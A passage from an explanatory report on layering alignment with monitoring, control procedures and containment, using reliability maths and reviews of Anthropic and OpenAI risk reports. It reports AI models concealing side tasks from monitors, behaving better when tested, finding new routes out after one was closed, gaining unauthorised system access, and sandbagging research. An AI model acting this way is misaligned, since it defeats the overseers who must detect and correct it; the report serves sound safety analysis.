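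Littlewood and Povyakalo also give bounds for an assessor who knows the average of each probability and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The next table applies their bounds and the other methods to the two-world example.

| Method | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Multiply the averages | 11.7% |
| Multiply the averages and add the covariance | 16.3% |
| Set C to 0.2, as if every safeguard failed in the hard world | 21.7% |
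| Multiply the root mean squares of pA and pB | 22.4% |
| Add one standard deviation to each average, then multiply | 37.6% |

Only the first method gives a figure below the true risk. The last method formalizes an argument that Littlewood and Povyakalo have heard from assessors. The assessors multiply two deliberately pessimistic figures and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. The pessimism is enough if each figure is pessimistic by at least one standard deviation, but here the result is more than twice the true risk.

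### How much testing can show

Testing can measure pA directly, but it is a weak source of evidence about pB. A system that passes every test may be perfect, or it may just fail very rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, meaning a failure rate below some very small number ε. The bound becomes

ε · (1 − pB) + pA · pB

where pB is now the probability that the system is not quasi-perfect. They suggest choosing ε so that a failure is unlikely during the system's whole working life. For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of about 1 in 10,000 gives 99% confidence of no failures.

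The same change helps with approximate alignment. If "alignment holds" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe rather than none, the new term would add only about 0.03 percentage points (0.001 × 0.336) to the risk in the running example.

Quasi-perfection is easier to support with tests than strict perfection, but it can take many tests. In one example, Zhao and colleagues start from a 22% chance of perfection, roughly the share of Knight and Leveson's programs that never failed, and set ε at one in a million. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the program is not quasi-perfect could still be as high as 74%. After 10 million, it is at most about 0.01%, but the probability that the program is not strictly perfect could still be as high as 76%.

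A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors who won't commit to a full set of beliefs would commit to a few numbers, since a mistake would have the same legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task remains difficult, but answer that an assessor who can't supply even these numbers is in no position to make trustworthy claims by this method and should refuse to.

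### Alignment as the possibly perfect part

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about reactors and aircraft, so applying their result to alignment is only an analogy. It has some appeal because an aligned system would never cause the catastrophe, however many opportunities it got, just as a perfect shutdown system never fails. The pessimistic second step of the proof also suits AI, since it means assuming that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe whenever the safeguards would miss it.

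The third step is the problem, because a misaligned AI system helps to choose the situations its safeguards face, whereas a flaw in Sizewell B's secondary system has no effect on which emergencies the reactor faces. Alignment failure is therefore evidence about whether the safeguards will miss. Suppose they would miss 1% of dangerous actions in situations that arise in ordinary use, but 40% in the situations a misaligned system would bring about. With alignment failing 66.4% of the time, the theorem would seem to limit the risk to 0.7%, but the true risk could be as high as 26.6%.

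A developer can correct the calculation by using the 40% figure. Ordinary use would show only the 1%, so the developer has to measure the 40% in control evaluations against a model that imitates a misaligned system.

Alignment is also much harder to verify than a simple circuit. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) argues that engineers can't deduce a neural network's behaviour from its elements, even though they know what each element computes. Even if they could, they would need a correct specification to check it against, and correct specification is one of the alignment components in doubt. Testing isn't enough either, because a misaligned system may behave well in every situation the testers think of.

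Alignment may not stay fixed, either. The proof assumes that the simple system is the same on every demand, but developers often train an AI system further after its release. In terms of the urns, each round of training draws a new ball. If one round had a 10% chance of undoing alignment that had held until then, the probability of failed alignment would rise from 66.4% to 69.8%, and evidence from before the update would not reveal the change. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) likewise predicts that systems that keep adapting will be harder to assure than static ones.

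### A safeguard as the possibly perfect part

Engineers usually assign the roles the other way round. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to aircraft in which a complex system does the work and a simple monitor, the part that might be perfect, raises an alarm if the system breaks a safety rule. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a similar use of monitors in autonomous vehicles to reduce how much people need to trust machine-learning components.

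In the combined plan, a simple form of containment may be the best candidate for verification. Suppose a developer can choose between two versions of it that each miss 10% of alignment failures on average. The ordinary version has weaknesses that appear in 10% of situations. The verified version has a 10% chance of a design flaw, and we assume it is useless if flawed and never fails otherwise. Monitoring and control procedures together miss 20% of failures, as in the original example.

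| Containment | Risk if failures are independent | Highest risk if the overlap is unknown | Risk if the AI system finds every weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| Verified | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The two versions look equally good if we assume independence. If the overlap is unknown, the ordinary version may miss only failures that the other safeguards also miss, and the risk could be 6.6% (0.664 × 0.1). The verified version keeps the risk at 1.3% if the chance of a flaw is unrelated to how well alignment and the other safeguards work.

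The difference is greatest against an opponent that can choose when to act, because a verified version without a flaw has no weak moments to exploit. A funder who compared the two projects by their average miss rates would overlook this advantage.

Verifying a single alignment component would not have the same effect, because the other two could still fail.

To make this argument, a developer would first have to define the harm that containment must prevent, in terms precise enough to check. The developer would then need a proof or an exhaustive analysis of the containment as built, including every service it relies on, and would have to redo it after each change. A service with unknown flaws, such as the package service in the Hugging Face incident, would have to be included in the analysis or removed. The developer would still have to measure a miss rate for the other safeguards against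 a simulated misaligned system.

The developer would also need a figure for C. A 2% chance that a shared mistake makes every safeguard useless would double the risk with verified containment, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Halving the chance of a design flaw would then lower the risk only to 2.0%.

A safeguard can also work as designed and still do harm if it checks the wrong property. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to regain control. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in perfecting a monitor if the property it checks is a poor indicator of danger. Research on verifiable AI safeguards therefore has to include studying which simple, checkable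 properties reliably separate safe actions from catastrophic ones.

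## What happens when safeguards must hold over many attempts?

The 9.3% risk in the running example holds only if a misaligned system tries to cause a catastrophe just once, or if its developers stop using it the first time a safeguard catches it. If they keep running the system after blocking an attempt, it can try again, and even good safeguards will eventually miss an attempt. The developers' response to a catch can therefore reduce the risk more than catching a larger share of attempts would.

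### The chain inside a safeguard

Monitoring has two steps, noticing a harmful action and stopping it in time, or three if someone must also understand the alert. Suppose noticing, understanding and stopping succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.83, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. Monitoring then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.83, or about 60%, of harmful actions, as in the running example.

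| Link made perfect | Monitoring catches | Risk of the combined plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 9.3% |
| Detection | 66% | 7.8% |
| Understanding the alert | 75% | 5.9% |
| Response in time | 72% | 6.5% |

Detection is the strongest of the three links, so it is the least worth improving. Even with a perfect detector, a developer would fail to stop a third of harmful actions, because staff would misread some alerts and act too late on others.

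Engineers who protect nuclear sites have long calculated whether a response to an intrusion will come in time. In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) combined detection, assessment, communication, delay and response time in a method simple enough for a programmable calculator. A later version for personal computers, *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, defines the result as the probability that guards arrive before the intruders finish.

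Suppose guards need 10 minutes to arrive. Intruders pass one sensor when they have 20 minutes of work left and another when they have 2 minutes left. If each sensor independently detects them 80% of the time, at least one detects them 96% of the time. But the second sensor's alarm comes too late, so the guards interrupt only 80% of intrusions. Adding a barrier after the second sensor that takes 10 minutes to break through would raise this to 96% without changing the sensors.

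Control procedures can serve as that barrier. If a waiting period before irreversible actions raised the chance of a timely response from 0.83 to 1, the risk would fall to 6.5%, even if the waiting period stopped nothing by itself. The earlier result that safeguards are substitutes therefore holds only if one safeguard doesn't give another more time.

In the Hugging Face incident, the response came after the attack was over. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. A faster response may also require staff who feel free to stop work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a good safety culture makes it more legitimate for individuals to refuse to proceed when they foresee a failure.

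### One hundred attempts

Suppose a misaligned system makes 100 independent attempts to get past safeguards that together miss 1% of attempts, and any missed attempt would be catastrophic. If the system keeps running after each blocked attempt, the safeguards catch all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk of catastrophe is about 63%. If operators stop using the system after the first catch, the risk is only 1%, because the first attempt either gets caught, which ends the system's use, or causes a catastrophe.

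Most real responses fall between these two cases. Let M be the joint miss rate, n the number of attempts, and r the probability that a catch leads developers to end the system's use or correct it so that it makes no further attempts. Then

risk = M · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

where q = (1 − M)(1 − r) is the probability that the safeguards catch an attempt and the system goes on to make another.

| Chance that a catch ends the attempts | Risk with a 1% joint miss rate | Risk with a 0.5% joint miss rate |
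|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 26% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

If developers never act on a catch, halving the joint miss rate lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. Ending the attempts after one catch in ten instead lowers it to 9.2%. Reducing the risk to 2% through better safeguards alone would require a joint miss rate fifty times smaller. Improving the response has less of an advantage once the response is fairly reliable. If half of all catches already end the attempts, making the response perfect cuts the risk by about half, as does halving the joint miss rate.

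The original running example has a joint miss rate of 14%, so its risk rises quickly with repeated attempts. With blocking alone, the risk is 35% after five attempts and 63% after 20, close to the 66.4% risk with alignment and no safeguards.

A correction has to remove the tendency to make attempts, or at least close every route to harm. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI closed one route to the internet, but the agents soon found another. OpenAI later concluded that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, and that alignment had failed as much as security.

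Developers must also end use of every copy of the system. If 100 copies each make an attempt at the same time, the risk is again 63%, however firmly the developers respond afterwards. If the copies act one after another, but ten more attempts follow the first before a shutdown takes effect, the risk is 10.5% instead of 1%.

### When attempts are not independent

The 63% figure is too high if the safeguards tend to miss either all of a system's attempts or none of them. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the safeguards have a permanent flaw that lets every attempt through, and otherwise they stop every attempt. The total risk is then 1% whether the system makes one attempt or a million.

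The verified containment in the previous section has another advantage when it must hold over many attempts. It had a 10% chance of a design flaw and otherwise never failed. A version that independently missed 10% of attempts would be equally reliable against a single attempt. Over 20 attempts, however, it would have an 88% chance of missing at least one, while the verified version's chance would still be 10%.

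An estimate that assumes a constant miss rate is too low if a system learns from blocked attempts. Suppose the joint miss rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. The chance of at least one miss in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with 9.6% if the rate stays at 1%. Newer systems may be more likely to keep trying. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, whereas its model for long-running tasks often continued.

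OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reviews the whole task, since a series of steps can lead to harm even if each looks acceptable. Such a monitor can also treat repeated blocked attempts as evidence about the system. When it catches an attempt, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The chance that this prevents further attempts therefore depends partly on the user's judgement.

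### What false alarms cost

Although ending use after the first catch is so effective, stopping a system at every alarm is a problem because many alarms are false. Yang points out that a harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single layer is enough to raise a false alarm. Adding safeguards therefore reduces misses and increases false alarms.

Suppose a system takes a million harmless actions and ten harmful ones each day, and each of three safeguards independently flags one harmless action in 1,000. Together they raise about 3,000 false alarms a day, or at least 300 for each harmful action they detect. Stopping the system at every alarm would mean stopping it about every 29 seconds, which would be worthwhile only if ignoring one real alarm did more harm than 300 unnecessary stops.

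Developers could require at least two of the three safeguards to agree before anything is stopped. If the false alarms are independent, this reduces them to about three a day. However, it raises the risk in the running example to 36.5%, as calculated earlier, because two safeguards must work instead of one.

A less disruptive approach is to pause at the first alarm and end use only after someone has investigated. This makes it more important that staff understand the alert, and false alarms can make that less likely. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes alarm fatigue, in which operators start to ignore warnings, and suggests that better monitoring tools can reduce it. Suppose a more sensitive detector raises detection from 0.9 to 0.95, but the extra alerts lower the chance that staff understand a real one from 0.8 to 0.75. The share that monitoring catches then falls slightly,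 from 59.8% to 59.1%.

Frequent interruptions can also lead people to disable a safeguard. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, observes that the most dedicated workers defeat security measures that interfere with their work, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

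### Learning from caught failures

A caught failure can also help developers improve alignment. After OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, it turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training for better recall of instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, which would improve persistence in the running example.

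The evidence that these changes worked is encouraging but limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before. The company judged all the remaining misses low-severity. But it had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

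OpenAI also observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. It published this assessment on 20 July 2026, the same day it connected suspicious activity in its own systems to the Hugging Face breach. The breach came from hacking tests rather than this deployment, but OpenAI had failed to notice it for about a week. A few weeks without an observed failure are therefore only modest reassurance.

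Developers will also learn most about the failures their safeguards catch most easily. In the two-world example, the safeguards catch 96% of alignment failures in the easy world and 27% in the hard world. About 89% of caught failures come from the easy world, but 89% of catastrophes would happen in the hard one. Research based on caught failures could make steady progress without addressing most of the danger.

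The use of catches in training has a further limit, because training a system against a monitor can make the monitor less informative.

### Shirking

Safeguards can also change how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Besides common-mode failure, he described the dangers of shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work, and overcompensation, in which organisations take more risks once they feel protected.

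Reviewers may read less carefully if they know that others will check the same work. This kind of shirking requires people who know about one another, so it doesn't affect mechanical backups such as spare pumps. Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down despite reviews by more than 100 people.

Estimates of the harm from shirking depend heavily on how we model it. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) compares Sagan's assumption with milder ones. In each case, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes all of the guards less effective.

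| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 percentage points (Sagan) | Each addition multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force. Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard slightly reduces effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. Bunn finds the multiplicative versions more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think such forces are useless. He adds that larger forces may make each guard more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight are likely to run away.

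Bunn knew of no public data on the strength of these effects. He recommended collecting some from mock attacks, but guards know when a mock attack is taking place and are likely to shirk less. A test of people who review AI actions would have the same problem if the reviewers knew which cases were tests.

In the running example, monitoring reduces the risk from 23.2% to 9.3%. Even if reviewers relied on monitoring so much that control procedures stopped working altogether, the risk would be 18.6%. Monitoring would increase the risk only if containment deteriorated as well, for example because engineers stopped maintaining it. If control procedures and containment both became useless, the risk would be 26.6%.

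### Overcompensation

Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after unusual cold caused two O-rings sealing a joint in a booster rocket to fail. The second ring was a backup for the first. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his account of the night before the launch. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, which was responsible for the booster, had supported a postponement but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring. They didn't consider that the cold might weaken both rings.

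Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers were following NASA's normal procedures for accepting risk. Sagan objects that Vaughan doesn't explain why nobody insisted on more time. Faith in the backup could explain that, and a Thiokol manager later described this reasoning, but the other influences may also have played a part.

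We can calculate how much extra risk-taking would cancel the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk per use from p to p/2, and developers respond by doubling the number of uses from n to 2n. When the total risk is small, it is approximately the risk per use times the number of uses:

2n · p/2 = n · p

If a safeguard divides a small risk per use by k, the total risk returns to about its original level once exposure has grown k times. For example, ten uses at 1% each carry a total risk of 9.56%, and 20 uses at 0.5% each carry 9.54%. Exposure can also grow if developers give the system broader permissions or more dangerous tasks.

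If a safeguard halves the risk per use, developers can reasonably choose to use the system twice as much, since they may get twice the benefit for the same total risk. But they can increase the total risk if they overestimate the protection. For example, if they believe a safeguard has cut the risk per use to a tenth when it has only halved it, and they use the system ten times as much, the total risk rises about fivefold.

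Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a simulation of guards at dangerous facilities. Shirking alone wasted money but didn't reduce security below its starting level. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that each guard always remains somewhat effective, which rules out the collapse in Sagan's model.

Overcompensation by itself didn't backfire either, because the simulated managers opened more facilities when they felt secure but reduced activity when they noticed security had fallen. In longer runs that also included infiltrators among the guards, the growing number of facilities eventually reduced security, even when the attackers started out weak.

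OpenAI paused access after it observed new failures, much as the managers reduced activity. This kind of correction depends on warnings that arrive before a catastrophe. Safeguards could remove those warnings by postponing the first visible failure until a system is more powerful. *AI Safety* (2024) compares this possibility to chalk that helps a doomed climber get higher before she falls.

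## How do AI developers combine alignment and safeguards in their safety arguments?

AI developers intend safeguards to prevent harm if alignment fails, but they usually rely on both alignment and safeguards when they argue that a system is safe enough to use. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from one of its models as "very low but not negligible". It based the rating on evidence about the model's goals, its abilities and the monitoring around it, and considered none of these sufficient alone. Much of that evidence depended on one assumption, that the model was not capable enough to hide what it was doing.

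### Safety cases and thresholds

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies it to AI, where the argument has to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

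"Acceptably safe" implies a threshold, and a threshold can make every part of a plan necessary to the argument even if any one part could prevent the harm. Suppose the developer in the running example would accept a risk of up to 10%. (This figure is illustrative, and far too high for a real catastrophe.)

| What the developer can count on | Risk | Acceptable at 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment as estimated and all three safeguards | 9.3% | yes |
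| The same without containment | 13.3% | no |
| The same without control procedures | 18.6% | no |
| The same without monitoring | 23.2% | no |
| All three safeguards, with alignment certain to fail | 14% | no |
| Alignment as estimated and no safeguards | 66.4% | no |

The safety case fails if the developer loses any safeguard or the evidence for alignment. If a 15% risk were acceptable, however, the developer could lose containment or the evidence for alignment, but not both, since the risk would then be 20%. Whether the safety case needs a given part therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on the structure of the plan.

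Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first attempt at such an argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They called it a "risk report" because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that the company had reached a particular safety threshold.

### Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6

The pilot mainly covered Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that it had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one.

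Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 applies a more detailed version of this argument to Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic makes four claims about the model:

1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
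2. An assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason out of sight and to carry out long plans, so it would struggle to do serious harm while monitored.

The first claim relies partly on experience. Earlier models were widely used without showing signs of consistent dangerous goals, and Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor. Anthropic's researchers have also deliberately trained misaligned models and found it hard to make their misbehaviour both consistent and subtle. Anthropic acknowledges that this argument would not cover every future model, because it depends on having already used a similar model that was not much weaker.

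The second and third claims must both hold, because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could have faked it. In one test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a side task while appearing to work only on its main task, and it succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't consider this strong evidence, partly because it has no human results for comparison.

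Anthropic has also tested its assessment methods on models it deliberately made misaligned or odd. An automated audit identified the unusual behaviour in seven out of ten cases in one exercise, and recognised all four misaligned models in another. In a third exercise, a person working with an automated auditor found all three saboteurs without accusing either of the two harmless models. These are good results, but the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic notes that more capable models would be the most likely to escape detection.

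The fourth claim and the safeguards form another chain. Anthropic's safeguards included reports from staff, automated monitoring of a sample of coding work, restrictions on what some agents could do, review of code changes, and security around the model. Anthropic did not consider any of these very strong alone, but it was reasonably confident that together they would catch a model of this ability if it made many suspicious attempts. However, it had not tested its automated monitors from end to end, so it had no measured miss rate for the whole process.

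### Backups for a conclusion and backups for a plan

The first claim backs up the second and third, because experience with earlier models would still be some reason for trust if the assessment turned out to be unreliable. This backup differs from a safeguard because it only adds support for the claim that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals. If the model did have them, only the safeguards could prevent harm.

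Anthropic therefore needs evidence of both kinds, and it calls its prior expectations, alignment findings, capability findings and safeguards "load-bearing" for most routes to harm. It warns that a substantial change to any of them could raise the risk substantially. Its ratings for eight routes show how the balance between alignment and safeguards varies:

| Route to later catastrophe | Model's lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring and related safeguards |
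|---|---|---|
| Many small acts of deliberately poor safety research | strong | weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | moderate | moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code that help future misaligned models | moderate | moderate |
| Tampering with the training data of future models | strong | moderate |
| Escape from the company's computers | moderate | moderate |
| Lasting unauthorised operation inside the company | moderate | weak |
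| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | moderate | moderate |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | strong | weak |

The entries rate how much each factor reduces the risk. The safeguards are never rated strong, and they are rated weak for three routes. Strong evidence about goals compensates for this in two of the three. For the third, lasting unauthorised operation inside the company, the evidence about goals is only moderate, and Anthropic's summary lists no other moderate or strong protection.

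The number of harmful actions a route requires partly explains these ratings. More attempts raise the risk if one undetected action is enough for a catastrophe, as in the earlier calculation with 100 attempts, but lower it if the system must avoid detection every time. Suppose a monitor reviews a tenth of all actions and recognises 80% of the harmful ones it reviews, so it catches 8% of harmful actions. If the catches are independent, a plan with three harmful actions would escape notice 78% of the time, but a plan with 50 would escape only 1.5% of the time.

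This advantage disappears if each action looks like an ordinary mistake, as with deliberately poor research. A monitor that catches only 0.1% of such actions would have a 95% chance of missing all 50. For this kind of sabotage, Anthropic relies mainly on its claims about the model's goals. It reasons that a model would need consistent goals to underperform so often and in so many settings, and that the assessment would probably have found such goals.

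### METR's reviews

METR reviewed both the pilot and the report on Opus 4.6, with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. According to Bowman and colleagues, METR and an internal team endorsed the pilot's rating but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. For Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

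METR's main disagreement was about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR thought this might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

Anthropic had considered the problem and judged it manageable for this model. Opus 4.6 reasoned about being tested roughly as often as its predecessor, and that reasoning affected its behaviour moderately, mostly by making it less willing to help with misuse. Anthropic also used data from real work and repeated most of its important tests using methods meant to stop the model from believing it was being tested. The minor behaviour METR mentions is still evidence against relying on the assessment alone, because it shows that the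 assessment missed some misalignment.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to cause a visible incident in that time. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerously misaligned, and a 50% chance that such a model would cause a visible incident within weeks. If no incident occurs, the reviewer's estimate of dangerous misalignment should fall to 5.3%. If the chance of a visible incident were only 10%, the estimate should fall only to 9.1%.

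There is reason to think the true effect is closer to the second figure, because Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage among outside users and relied on them to report what they saw. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model could avoid noticeable misbehaviour for many months, though it thinks such a model is very unlikely to arise without earlier failures that would give a warning. Public use provides better evidence about misalignment that appears often and openly than about misalignment that is rare or hidden.

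METR's agreement with Anthropic about sabotage carries some weight because METR doesn't always accept Anthropic's conclusions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a rating of "very low" for the separate risk that Opus 4.6 might automate research and development.

### Which claims the conclusion could lose

For each of the four claims about Opus 4.6, the following table shows what would remain of the argument if that claim were false or unsupported.

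| Claim lost | What it would also weaken | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training rarely produces dangerous goals | little else | the assessment and the safeguards |
| The assessment found no dangerous goals | little else | experience with earlier models, and the safeguards |
| The model could not hide such goals | the assessment | experience with earlier models, and the safeguards |
| The model is poor at hidden reasoning and long plans | the assessment and the safeguards | mainly experience with earlier models |

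The conclusion could probably still hold if METR's doubts about the assessment were correct, though with less confidence, because the safeguards would remain. It would not hold without the fourth claim, because the same limits on the model's ability that make monitoring effective also make it unlikely that the model could deceive its assessors.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of dangerous goals and that the safeguards would miss 20% of the resulting attempts. The risk would be 0.4%. If losing the assessment raised the chance of dangerous goals to 10%, the risk would be 2%. If losing the capability claim raised that chance to 10% and the miss rate to 80%, the risk would be 8%, twenty times the original.

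The claim about ability was also the one most likely to stop being true. None of the 16 Anthropic employees in an internal survey thought that improved tools could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But most of the automated tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, and Anthropic expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

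### Why the rating rose in August 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had in rare cases tried to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic's June report on Claude Mythos 5 rated the risk as "very low", though the executive summary said "low" until Anthropic corrected it. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low".

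The August assessment covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. A commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), sets out its structure. Anthropic divides misalignment that arises without anyone intending it into three kinds, and calculates the risk from each as

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

This resembles the formula for the combined plan, with an added term for how harmful a failure would be. It also drops the running example's simplifying assumption that the safeguards have the same miss rates against every alignment failure.

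| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view before mitigation | Anthropic's view of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known from observation | it occurs, but the expected harm is low | likely to work |
| Unknown and present in most situations | very unlikely to occur | somewhat likely to work |
| Unknown and present only in particular situations | expected harm is low, with less confidence | likely to work |

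In the middle row, where Anthropic has limited confidence in its safeguards, the argument depends mostly on alignment. In the top row, the misalignment has already happened, so the argument depends on mitigation and on the misalignment doing limited harm.

The case for mitigation depends on four steps. For most reversible harms that begin inside Anthropic, the company argues that a model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would happen where the company monitors, that the company would detect at least one, and that it would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about 66%.

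Anthropic's most important claim, again about ability, is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In the illustrative figures above, a 5% chance that the model is much better at hiding than its developers believe would make the risk 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 0.8%. About half of that risk comes from the 5% chance.

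Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the higher rating. Two weeks before, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and that a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

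Anthropic kept all of its main claims after the incidents. According to Mowshowitz, it thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The Hugging Face incident, for example, reduced its confidence that severe misalignment would arise only if someone trained for it. This is a reasonable response to evidence that a whole argument may be flawed, but it makes the rating harder to check because Anthropic attaches no numbers to the two labels.

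Anthropic also changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, for an unrelated reason. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the change to the discovery that a classifier had had a gap for eleven months. Anthropic had therefore overestimated its protection in the earlier rating.

Mowshowitz is inclined to rate the misalignment risk as "medium". He points out that Anthropic found its own three incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, which casts doubt on the step in the argument where Anthropic detects at least one attempt. He also notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so the overall rating could not be "very low", whatever the other claims established.

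He objects to the middle row of the table because pervasive, unknown misalignment has already escaped detection, so he doubts that Anthropic would have mitigated it. The same reasoning applies to the running example, where the miss rate has to be the rate for failures that got past the assessment.

Suppose half of all misaligned models misbehave openly and half conceal their misbehavior, and that the assessment and the monitoring each catch 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Monitoring would miss 50% of all misaligned models. But nine in ten of the misaligned models that pass the assessment conceal their misbehavior, so monitoring would miss 82% of those that pass. A better assessment of the same type would let fewer misaligned models through, but monitoring could miss an even larger share of them.

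### What OpenAI requires before training continues

OpenAI set out requirements for proceeding with training instead of publishing a similar rating. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it described monitoring, alignment and security as three "reinforcing safeguards", whereas the combined plan treats alignment as separate from safeguards.

OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also required stronger isolation for its research systems and kept a significant number of tasks paused until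 they met the new standard.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level of AI development and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the main requirements:

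- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.

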